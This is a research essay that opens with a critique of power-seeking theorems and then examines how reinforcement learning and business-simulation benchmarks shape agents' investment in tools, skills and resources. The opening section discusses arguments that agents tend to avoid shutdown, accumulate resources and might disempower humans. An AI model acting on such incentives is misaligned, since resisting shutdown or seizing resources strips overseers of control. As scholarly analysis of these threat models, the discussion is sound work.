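*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) reports another result by Gallow. If we assume little about how designers build AI systems, we can only conclude that agents will tend to keep their options open, keep their current goals and leave less to chance. In a later paper, Thorstad adds Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. The best reply is that people can also close off an agent's options, most obviously by shutting it down. Whether the agent gains by disempowering people depends on how much they offer it, how much they threaten it and how many resources the attempt would take, and counting options doesn't measure any of these.

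Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues don't support the claim that the case for catastrophic risk needs. They show that agents tend to preserve options and avoid shutdown, and only suggest, without much argument, that agents will accumulate resources. Thorstad is right about the proof, but Turner and colleagues label the suggestion a conjecture and warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The conjecture is also plausible where resources are easy to obtain and useful for a long time, though this is a narrower claim.

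Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two values produces a person who would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Similarly, if most shuffled versions of an agent's reward function favour avoiding shutdown, that doesn't make the agent likely to avoid it. Designers choose reward functions, and training shapes what an agent learns from them.

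Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They suspect that the goals people actually choose also favour power-seeking, such as rewarding an agent every time it cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine. An agent that has been shut down can't earn any of those rewards. This is a good reply for tasks that continue indefinitely, because each further reward is another reason for the agent to keep operating. It is much weaker for an agent with a single short task, like the coffee-fetching robot.

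Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could neutralise dangerous agents by giving them access to it. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, then counting states isn't a reliable way to predict behaviour.

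A defender of the theorem can accept the second half of the dilemma. An agent that cares about coffee, for example, would give every dream state the same reward, so for its purposes Dreamland is a single state. States of the outside world differ in how much coffee they contain, so it makes sense to count them separately. But then we have to know something about what the agent cares about before we count states, so the argument no longer works for completely unknown goals.

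Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat AI systems as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. The simplicity matters less than it seems for Turner and colleagues' results, which describe optimal behaviour for a given reward function, however the agent arrives at it. But trained policies may be far from optimal, so the results may not describe them.

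Thorstad points out in response to Benson-Tilsen and Soares that designers could give the human region a high weight, so that the agent would move resources into it. A high weight would help only if the agent valued the right things there. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about the human region still rearranges it to contain as many 1s as possible, whatever its inhabitants prefer.

An agent might also dislike seeking power, whatever it stands to gain. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion would override any incentive, so there is no acquisition that every agent would be certain to make. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so power-seeking could still be more likely than not. If designers can train an aversion into an agent, it adds a cost to every acquisition that the agent recognises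 as power-seeking. Like the penalties in the previous section, it deters only acquisitions worth less than that added cost.

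## How training produces or prevents investment behaviour

The theorems in the previous section describe optimal policies, whereas training adjusts a neural network in many small steps. Training can produce a policy that makes profitable purchases without anyone calculating a payback period. It can also eliminate such purchases before the policy has learned to use what it buys.

### Selection by return

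Suppose a developer has the file agent attempt the same 100-step task 16 times. In four attempts the agent happens to write the tool first and finishes 160 files each time. In the other twelve it starts on the files immediately and finishes 100 each time. The average is 115. GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the tool-writing attempts score +45 and the others −15. Training then makes the actions in the four tool-writing attempts more likely and the actions in the rest less likely.

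In 30-step episodes, the agent completes 20 files if it writes the tool and 30 if it doesn't, so training makes tool-writing rarer. The policy comes to follow the break-even rule for the episodes it trained on.

This works only if the attempts differ. If the agent doesn't write the tool in any of the 16 attempts, the group contains no evidence about it. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a paper on training language models to solve maths problems with tools, describes a similar limit. When all 16 sampled answers to a problem were wrong, they provided little information for training. The earlier pass mark of 90 files has the same effect, because every attempt meets it.

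Training episodes often vary in length. Suppose half last 30 steps and half last 100, and the agent can't tell which kind it is in. An agent that always writes the tool averages 90 files per episode, compared with 65 if it never does, so training favours writing the tool even though this loses 10 files in every short episode. This holds as long as more than one episode in seven is long. An agent that can see how many steps remain can learn to write the tool only when doing so increases its total.

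### The skill an acquisition requires

These examples assume that the agent uses a tool properly as soon as it gets one. Early in training, it often doesn't. Suppose buying a tool subtracts 1 point from the agent's return, and using it competently adds 5. If the agent uses the tool competently with probability q, and otherwise gains nothing from it, buying raises the average return only when q is greater than 0.2. A fully skilled agent gains 4 points per purchase. An agent with a q of 0.1 loses half a point on average, so training makes it buy less often, and it gets less practice at using what it buys.

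Whether such an agent learns to invest depends on how fast its skill improves compared with how fast it stops buying. If p is the chance of buying, the average return is p(5q − 1). In a simple model, p and q are each a logistic function of their own parameter, and training adjusts both parameters to raise the average return. The update to p's parameter is proportional to 5q − 1, which is negative at first, so the agent buys less often. The update to q's parameter is proportional to p, so skill improves more slowly as purchases become rare. The table shows how rare purchases become before q reaches 0.2, for an agent that begins by buying in half its episodes.

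| Skill at the start (q) | Lowest rate of buying |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45% of episodes |
| 5% | 23% of episodes |
| 2% | About 1 episode in 550 |
| 1% | About 1 episode in 8 million |

Once q passes 0.2, buying yields a net gain and the agent does it more often. An agent that starts at 5% cuts its purchases by about half and then recovers. One that starts at 1% effectively stops buying for good, because its purchase rate falls so low that a training run of a few hundred thousand episodes would probably contain no purchases. The figures assume that both numbers adjust equally fast, but a small difference in starting skill can decide the outcome.

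The threshold for any purchase is its cost divided by what competent use would bring in. The 20-point purchase from the break-even section yields 1 point per step, so the agent must use it competently at least 25% of the time if 80 steps remain and 80% of the time if 25 remain. A discount factor of 0.99 raises the 25% to 37%. Longer training episodes therefore also let an agent profit from a purchase earlier in training, while it is still clumsy.

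### Agents that never learned to explore

Norman and Clune demonstrated this obstacle in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), using agents that started with random networks. They trained the agents with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays several episodes in the same unfamiliar environment and remembers the earlier ones. Each agent aimed to maximise its total reward over all the episodes. As in the earlier bandit example, it invested in information.

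In one test, the agent chose 100 times among ten options. The first always gave 0.5 points. The others gave zero on average, though the best of them usually gave well over 0.5. Trying an unknown option therefore earned half a point less, on average, than choosing the first, and the agent could make up the difference only by going on to choose the best option it had found. Four of the five agents trained with RL², an established method, learned to pick the first option every time and scored exactly 50. First-Explore, Norman and Clune's own method, averaged about 128. When they reduced the first option's reward to zero, so that exploring no longer meant giving up a guaranteed reward, the RL² average rose from 56 to 118.

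Another test used a grid with eight hidden objects, each worth between −4 and 2 points. Stepping on a new object lost 1 point on average. A third of the objects had positive values, averaging 1 point, and the agent could return to those in each of the nine remaining episodes. A first visit was therefore worthwhile only if the agent made good use of more than three of its nine chances to return, a competent-use threshold of one third. RL² and a method called VariBAD soon produced agents that stayed still and scored about 0.2 points in total, compared with 2.0 for First-Explore.

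Another method, HyperX, adds a bonus for visiting new places and reduces it to zero over the course of training. Its agents moved around while the bonus lasted but then mostly learned to stay still too, even when Norman and Clune trained them for ten times as long.

However, the threshold may not be the whole explanation. In an easier version of the grid, where the agent needed to use just over one of its nine chances, the three established methods still earned less than 1 point, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore. Either the agents using those methods started with almost no skill, or something else limited their scores.

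The last test had a deadline like the ones in the break-even section. In a simulated maze, the agent could visit one of three goals in each of four episodes. Each goal had a 30% chance of being worth 1 point and a 70% chance of being worth −1. With n episodes left after the current one, trying a new goal was worth −0.4 + 0.3n points on average. This was 0.5 in the first episode, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third, so an agent should stop exploring after the second. Perfect play would average 0.64 points. First-Explore averaged 0.47, while every agent trained with RL² or VariBAD turned on the spot and earned nothing.

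First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies. The exploit policy is trained to earn as much as it can in one episode, given what earlier episodes revealed. The explore policy is rewarded for how well the exploit policy then does, so its own losses don't count against it. The developer weighs those losses after training, by testing how many episodes of exploring to allow before switching to the exploit policy. The drawback is that penalties for dangerous actions don't restrain the explore policy either. Norman and Clune mention a kitchen robot that might endanger people while trying out a recipe.

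Some agents learn to explore without such help. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that training on reward alone is enough if environments share recurring patterns, the agent has a memory and training credits actions with their delayed benefits. In their experiments, exploration disappeared when they removed the recurring patterns or the memory. This is compatible with Norman and Clune's results, in which RL² also learned to explore well when exploring didn't mean giving up a sure reward.

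### The same trap in language models

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, found a similar trap in a model that answers questions about images and videos. They gave the model new operations, such as zooming in on part of a picture. It already reasoned well in text, made many mistakes with the new operations and could answer many of the training questions without them. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore taught it to stop using the operations. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same tendency in a model rewarded only for accuracy, which often skipped the tools and guessed.

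Su and colleagues first trained the model on 7,500 worked examples, which raised its starting skill. They then added a bonus for using the operations and shrank it as the model's rate of use approached a target. A bonus works like a subsidy. If it covers half of the 1-point purchase, the required skill falls from 20% to 10%.

If the subsidy covers the full cost, the agent should buy even if it has no use for the purchase. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus for successful tool use on a similar model. The share of attempts that included a tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy barely improved. *ToolVision* (2026) instead limits the bonus to questions where comparing results with and without tools shows that tools help that particular model.

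Training can also lead to too much tool use even when the reward includes no bonus for it. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct maths answers went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8, more than the problems required. This is probably because a reward for correctness doesn't penalise tool calls. Once a model can call a tool without spoiling its answer, even a tiny chance of benefit justifies another call. *Look Less, Reason More* (2025) describes both over-reliance on zooming and complete avoidance of it as common failures in models trained to zoom in on images.

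Between these extremes, *Learning to Use Tools* started from a model that had already learned the basics from examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its tool use from less than one call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose at the same time.

### Lengthening the horizon of training

If training counts rewards only up to the end of the current task, an acquisition that helps only with a later task earns no credit. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model three attempts at each task and credited each attempt with the rewards of later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The model wrote notes to itself between attempts. For an action in the first attempt, success in the second counted 60% as much as immediate success and success in the third counted 36%, whereas ordinary training would have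 counted neither. Success rates were 11 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

Later papers use variations on this idea. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents on the reward of the final episode in a series. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes an option, similar to First-Explore's remedy, to treat some attempts as exploration and give them no reward of their own.

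*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) applies the same principle to tools. It trains an agent on pairs of similar tasks, so that success with a skill in the second task also reinforces the decision to write it in the first. With only two tasks, the skill has one later use in which to recoup the effort of writing it. A skill that needs ten uses to recoup that effort would still look like a loss. Training on longer chains of tasks is more expensive, and it also reinforces investments with longer payback periods.

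### What pretraining may supply

Language models may start above the competent-use threshold for many acquisitions. Their training text includes a great deal about reading the manual first, asking for access before a job and writing a script for a repetitive task, and about what to do next, so they don't have to discover by chance how to use a login. If a language model starts with a 50% chance of using the 5-point purchase well, training will strengthen the purchase, whereas it will eliminate the purchase in a randomly initialised network that starts with a 1% chance.

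This is an inference, and testing it properly would require training the same agent with and without pretraining. It is also limited, because Su and colleagues' model fell into the trap despite its pretraining, though its training data probably lacked the image operations.

An experiment in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) fits the inference. It used 3,300 simulated tasks built from mathematical problems with computable solutions, such as managing a warehouse or routing a delivery vehicle. In each task, the agent has to discover hidden figures, such as the demand for each product, and make a series of decisions that affect what it can do in later periods. It receives a single score at the end, from 0 for matching a simple default strategy to 1 for the best result possible with full information.

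Researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on inventory, routing and bargaining tasks. After 34 updates based on about 35,000 attempts, its average score on five types of optimisation problem rose from 0.204 to 0.815, though it had trained on only two of the five. Its scores also rose on all eight types of task that were new to it, and its average balance at the end of a simulated year of running online shops more than tripled.

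Before training, the model scored 0.962 when it received the same problems written out in full. When it knew all the figures but had to act step by step, it scored only 0.231. Training raised that score to 0.875. So the model already had most of the mathematics but lacked the ability to carry out a plan in which early decisions restrict later ones. The untrained model did worse on larger problems. On a stocking task, its score fell from 0.432 with 6 items over 5 periods to 0.085 with 11 items over 11 periods. Separate models trained at those two sizes scored 0.843 and 0.946.

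Training changed the model's choice of words only slightly, by 0.089 nats per token on a standard measure of how far two models' predictions differ. Shen and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that training drew out abilities the model already had. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a small average change can include large changes at a few important decisions. The change was about three times as large early in an episode as in the middle.

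One example of what improved with training is a task in which the agent had a single budget of 29 units to spend on stock over seven periods. Before training, the model planned each period separately, spent 27 units in the first three and scored 0. After training, it planned all seven periods together and scored 1. The untrained model's early spending bought nothing that lasted, so it wasn't an investment.

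In a second pair, the agent could check the true value of each of eight items before buying. The untrained model checked four, started buying, and had too little money left when the best item reached its peak value. The trained model checked all eight before buying and scored 1.

The third pair involved 14 options and a charge for each inspection. Both models soon found the option they would eventually choose, worth 93.29. The untrained model went on to inspect all 14, paid 134 and finished with a loss of 40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and finished with 66.29.

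Shen and colleagues offer these pairs as illustrations, and the third does not reflect the averages well. Across tasks with paid inspections, the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376. Gains were also comparatively small, between 0.085 and 0.256, on tasks that limited the number of inspections. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that training can teach a model to plan over a whole episode than that it can teach a model to judge when information is worth paying for. It also relies on a single training run.

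### Equipment that earns its own reward

Agents without pretraining can also learn long chains of acquisitions. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a small network from scratch to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes equipment and fights through a dungeon. After 20 billion steps of training, the agent earned 71% of the maximum return. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and reached the sixth level of the dungeon. Making armour resembles a capital investment because the agent is exposed to monsters while it gathers the materials, but the finished armour makes the dungeon safer.

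But the game directly rewards the agent for making some equipment. It gives a reward the first time in each episode that the agent unlocks one of 67 achievements, including making a wooden pickaxe. If that reward covers the effort of making the pickaxe, the competent-use threshold is zero, and the agent can learn to make one before it learns to mine. The same may be true of armour. Training can start from such rewards because an untrained network can already earn some of them. In 1,000 episodes, an untrained network unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once, including the pickaxe.

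The Craftax agent shows that training can produce long chains of acquisitions when it rewards the intermediate steps, but not that the agent would make armour if the only benefit came later. To test that, a researcher could remove every reward for making equipment and keep the rewards for defeating enemies.

### How firms decide

Investment theory may be useful for studying a trained policy, despite the objection that the policy doesn't calculate anything and only repeats what worked. Much of what firms do is also repeating what worked, and economists still find investment theory useful for studying them.

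In *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) surveyed chief financial officers and compared their answers with those from two decades earlier. Their decision rules were simple and conservative, and had changed little. He suggests that finding the best decision is too hard in a complex and changing world, so managers keep rules that have worked well enough. The officers said they could rely on their companies' plans for only about two years ahead, which Graham gives as one reason firms often use the payback method.

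Surveys cited in *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) found that about 90% of large firms use a discount rate when they make investment decisions. But firms often set that rate by habit. Gormsen and Huber's team read 74,000 paragraphs from companies' calls with investors and recorded each firm's hurdle rate, the minimum return it required, along with its own estimate of its cost of capital. The software company Intuit, for example, had a hurdle rate of 15% in 2014 and put its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5%. Across the sample, hurdle rates averaged 15.7% and estimated costs of capital averaged 8.4%, though some firms raise their hurdle rates to cover overheads that they leave out of project forecasts.

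In textbook theory, a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital raises a firm's required return, or hurdle rate, by one point. Gormsen and Huber found no effect on average within two years and a rise of only a quarter of a point after three to four years. The relationship came close to one-to-one only after more than ten years. They cite a survey by Graham in which 41% of US firms had not changed their hurdle rate by a full percentage point even once in a decade.

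After 2002, the gap between firms' required returns (their hurdle rates) and their cost of capital grew mainly at firms with market power, probably because competition makes an excessive hurdle rate more expensive for firms with little market power. Similarly, training removes a bad habit quickly only if the habit loses a lot of reward in the episodes the policy encounters.

### How good a simple rule can be

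Crude investment rules can come close to the best timing. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, tested two rules on projects that a firm can postpone. One was to invest when the expected rate of return reaches 20%, and the other when the project is worth 1.5 times its cost. Over a wide range of projects, these rules generally captured at least half of the value that perfect timing would add, and often as much as 90%.

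The rules do well because moderate timing errors lose little value. In one of McDonald's cases, with a 12% discount rate, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.63 times its cost, but any threshold between 1.35 and 2.12 keeps at least 90% of the value of being able to wait. With a 5% discount rate, the best threshold is 2.96 and the range is 1.91 to 5.52. The rule can be less precise when the option to wait is more valuable. Waiting somewhat too long is usually better than investing too soon, and the plain NPV rule does worst because a firm that follows it loses the whole value of waiting.

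A 20% hurdle rate performs badly if a project's value hardly fluctuates, since the firm then waits for news that makes little difference. It adds nothing if the project's true discount rate is 20%, because it is then the same as the NPV rule. It can also make a firm wait too long if managers overlook the chance that a rival will take the opportunity, or if project values tend to return to a normal level. McDonald adds that a high hurdle may delay "platform investments", which make further profitable investments possible. This matters for agents because acquiring access or tools is often an investment of this kind.

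A learned habit has similar strengths and weaknesses. In the earlier example, setup takes 10 steps and makes an agent 25% faster, so it breaks even in a 50-step episode. The table shows how an agent does if it always sets up, whatever the episode's length.

| Episode length | Files without setup | Files with setup | Effect of the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12.5 | −38% |
| 40 | 40 | 37.5 | −6% |
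| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 62.5 | +4% |
| 200 | 200 | 237.5 | +19% |

An agent that invests out of habit loses little when an episode is slightly too short to recover the investment, but a lot when the episode is very short. A developer who trained the agent only on 200-step episodes would see nothing wrong with this behaviour.

Training also has difficulty correcting the small errors. Near 50 steps, the two choices give almost the same return, so chance differences between attempts can easily hide which is better. A break-even calculation should therefore predict a trained policy's choices poorly near the threshold. It should predict them better where one choice returns much more than the other, as long as the policy was trained on episodes of similar length and could already use what it acquired.

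## What language-model agents do when early spending pays later

Researchers can test these predictions on language-model agents in simulated businesses. The agent starts with some money, can spend it on things that pay off weeks or years later, and receives a score at the end. If it follows break-even reasoning, it should invest early, stop when too little time remains to recover the cost, and invest more when investing becomes cheaper.

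*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a football club for 20 simulated years. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) introduced AI-Work, a market where an agent spends each round either bidding for jobs or training a skill. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each agent a software start-up to run for 500 days. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight companies compete in one market, also for 500 days. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) put agents in charge of buying for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days.

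| Test | Length | Early spending that can pay later | What counts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football club, Wang and colleagues | 20 years | Facilities, youth academy | Honours from every season, plus the club's value in the last three |
| Job market, Chiu and colleagues | 100 rounds | Rounds spent training | Total earnings |
| Start-up, Chen and colleagues | 500 days | Research, advertising | Cash |
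| Rival companies, Yan and colleagues | 500 days | Capacity, research, stock | Cash, plus stock at about 30% of its cost |
| Wholesaler, Bansal and colleagues | 90 days | Stock, reliable deliveries | Profit, less a charge for lost customers |

The last column affects when an agent should stop investing. For the rival companies, extra capacity has no value on day 500, so it has to earn back its cost by then. In the football game, facilities still add to the club's value at the end, so an agent that builds late loses less.

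### Cutting back before the end

Wang and colleagues ran each of 15 models three times, with a different random seed, and so a different game world, for each run. An agent makes decisions 340 to 400 times in a run, and its only memory between them is a notebook it writes itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, 90.9. A script that could see the players' hidden abilities averaged 95.5, and a disciplined script without that information averaged 17.1.

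Facilities and youth academies take years to pay off. Wang and colleagues measured how much each agent's number of these investments per season changed from years 2–16 to years 17–20. This change had a rank correlation of −0.58 with the score, so agents that cut back more tended to score higher. Fable 5 went from 2.4 investments per season to 0.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra went from 1.4 to 0.4. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building facilities in year 19. Total spending on facilities had no correlation with the score, so timing seems to have mattered more than the amount.

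The correlation is in the direction payback reasoning predicts, but with only 15 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.85. The correlations for the separate seeds were −0.31, −0.34 and −0.28, all weaker than 0.52, a level that chance alone would reach or exceed, positive or negative, about one time in twenty with 15 models. Wang and colleagues also examined six behaviours, which raises the odds that at least one would pass that level by luck. Even a real correlation wouldn't show that cutting back caused the higher scores, because a model that manages better in general may both cut back and score higher. Scores also depend on much else, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the least willing to cut late spending but still came tenth.

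OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest mean score in the test with rival companies, which has a sharper deadline. In a run near the middle of its results, Astra set all its reorder targets to zero on day 490. Over the last ten days it bought nothing, took in $39,775 from its remaining stock and finished with 53 unsold units. Deliveries take 5 to 10 days, depending on the product, and unsold stock recovers less than a third of its purchase price. Astra therefore stopped at nearly the right time, though it could have reordered the fastest-arriving product for a few more days. Yan and colleagues picked this run after seeing the results, so it shows that Astra can stop buying at about the right time, but not how often it does.

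The start-up runs look more like the build-then-harvest plan. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained many customers early and then let the number fall to zero, Opus about halfway through and Sol by day 420. Fable 5 came closest to the plan, because it built a smaller customer base but kept it into the final week and was still earning from it at the end. On day 469 it forecast that weekly operating spending would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, Sol with $11.3 million and Opus with $2.4 million. This comparison uses only one run per model, chosen because it was that model's best.

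The football game also shows that a short test can favour the wrong agent. On one seed, the agents' order after five years had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with their final order, compared with 0.78 after fifteen years. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth, while Fable 5 was fifth after five years and finished first.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

An agent can also fail to invest when it has both money and time. Wang and colleagues measured idle cash by dividing each club's cash at the end of every season by its net worth. Agents with more idle cash tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.50 overall and −0.74, −0.60 and −0.34 on the separate seeds. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, which counts cash above three times the yearly wage bill at only 30% of its value. The pattern also has exceptions, such as GLM 5.2, which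 came sixth despite holding far more idle cash than Fable 5 (135% of net worth against 80%).

In a separate run, all 15 models competed in one league. In year 10, Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19, it noted that the scoring discounted its reserves and that it should spend them on young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits in reserve, compared with a starting draft budget of 100 million, and came twelfth of 16.

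Bansal and colleagues measured this gap between plans and actions on a larger scale, with more recent models. Their wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurant and catering customers. In some versions of the task, customers cut their orders by two thirds after three weeks of receiving 10% less than they ordered. An agent can prevent this by setting up shortfall cover, which automatically buys missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Cover is thus an investment, because the agent pays for it now and gets larger orders weeks later.

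Across 859 runs, only three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. They were GPT-6 Astra ($7,749), Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. A script based on wholesalers' usual practices earned $10,795.

For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues also compared what the agents wrote with what they did. All nine bought 5% to 42% less produce than the fixed rule. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. After long shortages, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes noted that they should order more, but they ordered more in only 8 of 50 cases. When Bansal and colleagues replayed those episodes with the noted orders placed, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Because the replay changes only the purchase, it is stronger evidence than a correlation that the agents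 lost value by not placing those orders.

The agents handled customer losses in much the same way. In 69 of the 323 quarters with reactive customers, agents linked falling orders to their own incomplete deliveries. In only 12 of those did they also extend cover to all six customers within three days. Grok 4.7 made the connection 26 times but never acted on it that quickly. On day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the falling orders on outside demand. It turned on cover on day 71, with less than three weeks left to benefit.

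One Gemini 4 Argon run did what the theory of paying for information recommends. It covered two of the six customers on day 2. On day 10 it compared the two groups, found that the uncovered customers' orders had roughly halved, and covered those four that morning.

A correct calculation in an agent's notes is therefore weak evidence that the agent will act on it, which limits how well an observer can forecast acquisitions by reading the agent's plans.

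### Spending that never comes back

Other agents invested too much. Yan and colleagues publish the costs in their market, so readers can calculate when extra capacity pays for itself. Each company can supply 60 units per day at first. The first expansion costs $12,000, takes 21 days to build, adds 30 units per day and raises running costs by $130 per day. The cheapest product sells for $14 more than it costs. If the company sells all 30 extra units, it gains $290 per day and recovers the $12,000 after 42 days of use, or 63 days after placing the order. If it sells only 10 extra units, it gains $10 per day and would need 1,200 days of use. Even a company that expands on the first day has to sell about 11 more units per day to break even by day 500.

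Demand was usually too low for that. Astra sold about 47 units per day on average and GPT-5.6 Sol about 60, though busy periods could have exceeded the limit. Astra spent an average of $21,000 per run on capacity and Sol spent $49,250. The $28,250 difference is larger than the $18,500 gap between their mean scores, although some of Sol's capacity probably served its higher sales. In one run, Astra cancelled its first expansion on day 7, noting that it had 25 units per day to spare, and got back $6,600 of the $12,000. Waiting a week before ordering would have saved the other $5,400.

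The worst mistakes bankrupted the company. On day 35 of one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had $339,000 and set its daily budgets to $75,000 for product development and $63,450 for marketing. Development spending takes seven days to have any effect, and the company failed on day 38. Doubao Seed 1.8 raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each, spent $469,372 in a day and went bankrupt four days later with a warehouse full of goods. Such a purchase can have a positive NPV if the calculation assumes that the company survives long enough to collect the returns. Yan and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate how companies fail, and only 16 of 216 companies went bankrupt.

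The start-ups, which begin with $1 million and no customers, more often failed to recover what they spent. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with. Nine other models survived at least one run but lost money, and the remaining four went bankrupt every time. Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in its other two runs.

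Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents so. None of the models they tested finished above $1 million. Either no investment could pay back in that time, in which case the best plan was to spend as little as possible, or some could and the agents failed to find them.

A simple program beat every model in the 500-day version, finishing with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated its advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjusted capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, an advantage no agent had. Even so, the result fits McDonald's finding that crude investment rules can do well.

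Fable 5 also chose investments that held their value longer. In this simulation, a competitor responds to product improvements by raising customers' expectations, so the improvements lose value much as they would through depreciation. The competitor is slower to catch up with improvements aimed at particular groups of customers. Fable 5 put 88% of its development spending into these targeted improvements, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs.

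### Choosing between earning and training

In AI-Work, an agent invests by giving up the chance to earn in a round and training one of four skills instead. Better skill affects its pay only indirectly, by raising its public reputation, which helps it win jobs or charge more. The table shows the division of time for eight models from 2025 and two fixed rules.

| Agent | Rounds spent training | Earnings over 100 rounds |
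|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.6% | $649 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 6.0% | $458 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0% | $443 |
| Fixed rule, specialist | 20.8% | $375 |
| Fixed rule, highest-paid jobs first | 11.1% | $284 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | $212 |

The two highest earners hardly trained, which may have been reasonable because each lesson takes longer to pay for itself than the one before. Skill starts at 0.4, and each lesson closes a tenth of the gap to 1, so the first lesson raises it to 0.46, a 15% increase. The market scores a bid by multiplying reputation to the power 0.6 by price to the power −0.4. If reputation also rises by 15%, the agent can charge about 23% more (1.15^1.5 ≈ 1.23) and be just as likely to win. If the lesson costs one round's income, it pays for itself in five rounds.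 The tenth lesson raises income by about 4.6% and takes 22 rounds to pay for itself, and the twentieth takes about 75.

These figures overstate the value of training because they are based on the assumptions that the agent's reputation fully reflects its skill, that its rivals don't improve and that it does only one kind of work. Even so, several early lessons seem likely to be worthwhile.

The low shares of rounds spent training also make sense because, under the market's rules, an agent that bids and wins nothing gets a free lesson in the skill its first-choice job requires. If it asks a high price for that job, it gets either good pay or the lesson it would have had by training, so choosing to train is rarely better. Llama 4 Maverick never chose to train, but it lost most of its bids, so it probably got many lessons anyway. The share of rounds spent training therefore understates how much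 the agents invested, and it can't show whether they invested the right amount.

The test also can't show whether agents cut back before the end. Every run lasted 100 rounds, but Chiu and colleagues told the agents that the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round. An agent that planned on this basis would allow for as much future work in round 95 as in round 5.

Changes in market conditions are a better test of whether agents reason about payback. In one experiment, payments collapsed to about $1 per job for ten rounds at a time and most jobs disappeared. Agents that trained during these downturns gave up almost no income, and the skill would still be valuable once the market recovered. Agents whose prompt asked them to assess themselves, study rivals and plan ahead trained in 8.9% of normal rounds and 25.3% of downturn rounds. With a simpler prompt, the share rose from 2.3% to 14.0%.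 Both increases are in the direction that payback reasoning predicts, but the results varied so much between runs that the margins of error overlap.

Chiu and colleagues also showed agents the previous round's winning prices and report that the agents then trained less, but their own robustness tests give little support to that claim. Visible prices lowered late winning bids in all ten versions of the market, but late training fell in only five. Over whole runs, the average share of training rose only from 19.3% to 19.4%. Payback reasoning could explain why training changed so little. A lasting fall in prices reduces the income an agent gives up by training and the income it gains later by about the same proportion, so the payback time stays about the same. A temporary slump would shorten the payback time, because it reduces only the income given up.

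When pay depended on the quality of the work, a lesson raised income directly as well as through reputation. The average share of training rose from 19.3% to 23.7%, with increases in eight of the ten versions. In the last ten rounds, however, it rose in only four versions. Each version had only five runs.

### What practice changed at the wholesaler

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train an agent to act on delayed consequences. They first trained an open model to imitate 65,235 actions from profitable runs by stronger models. The model got better at predicting the actions, but when it took over on day 60 of a quarter, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the original run.

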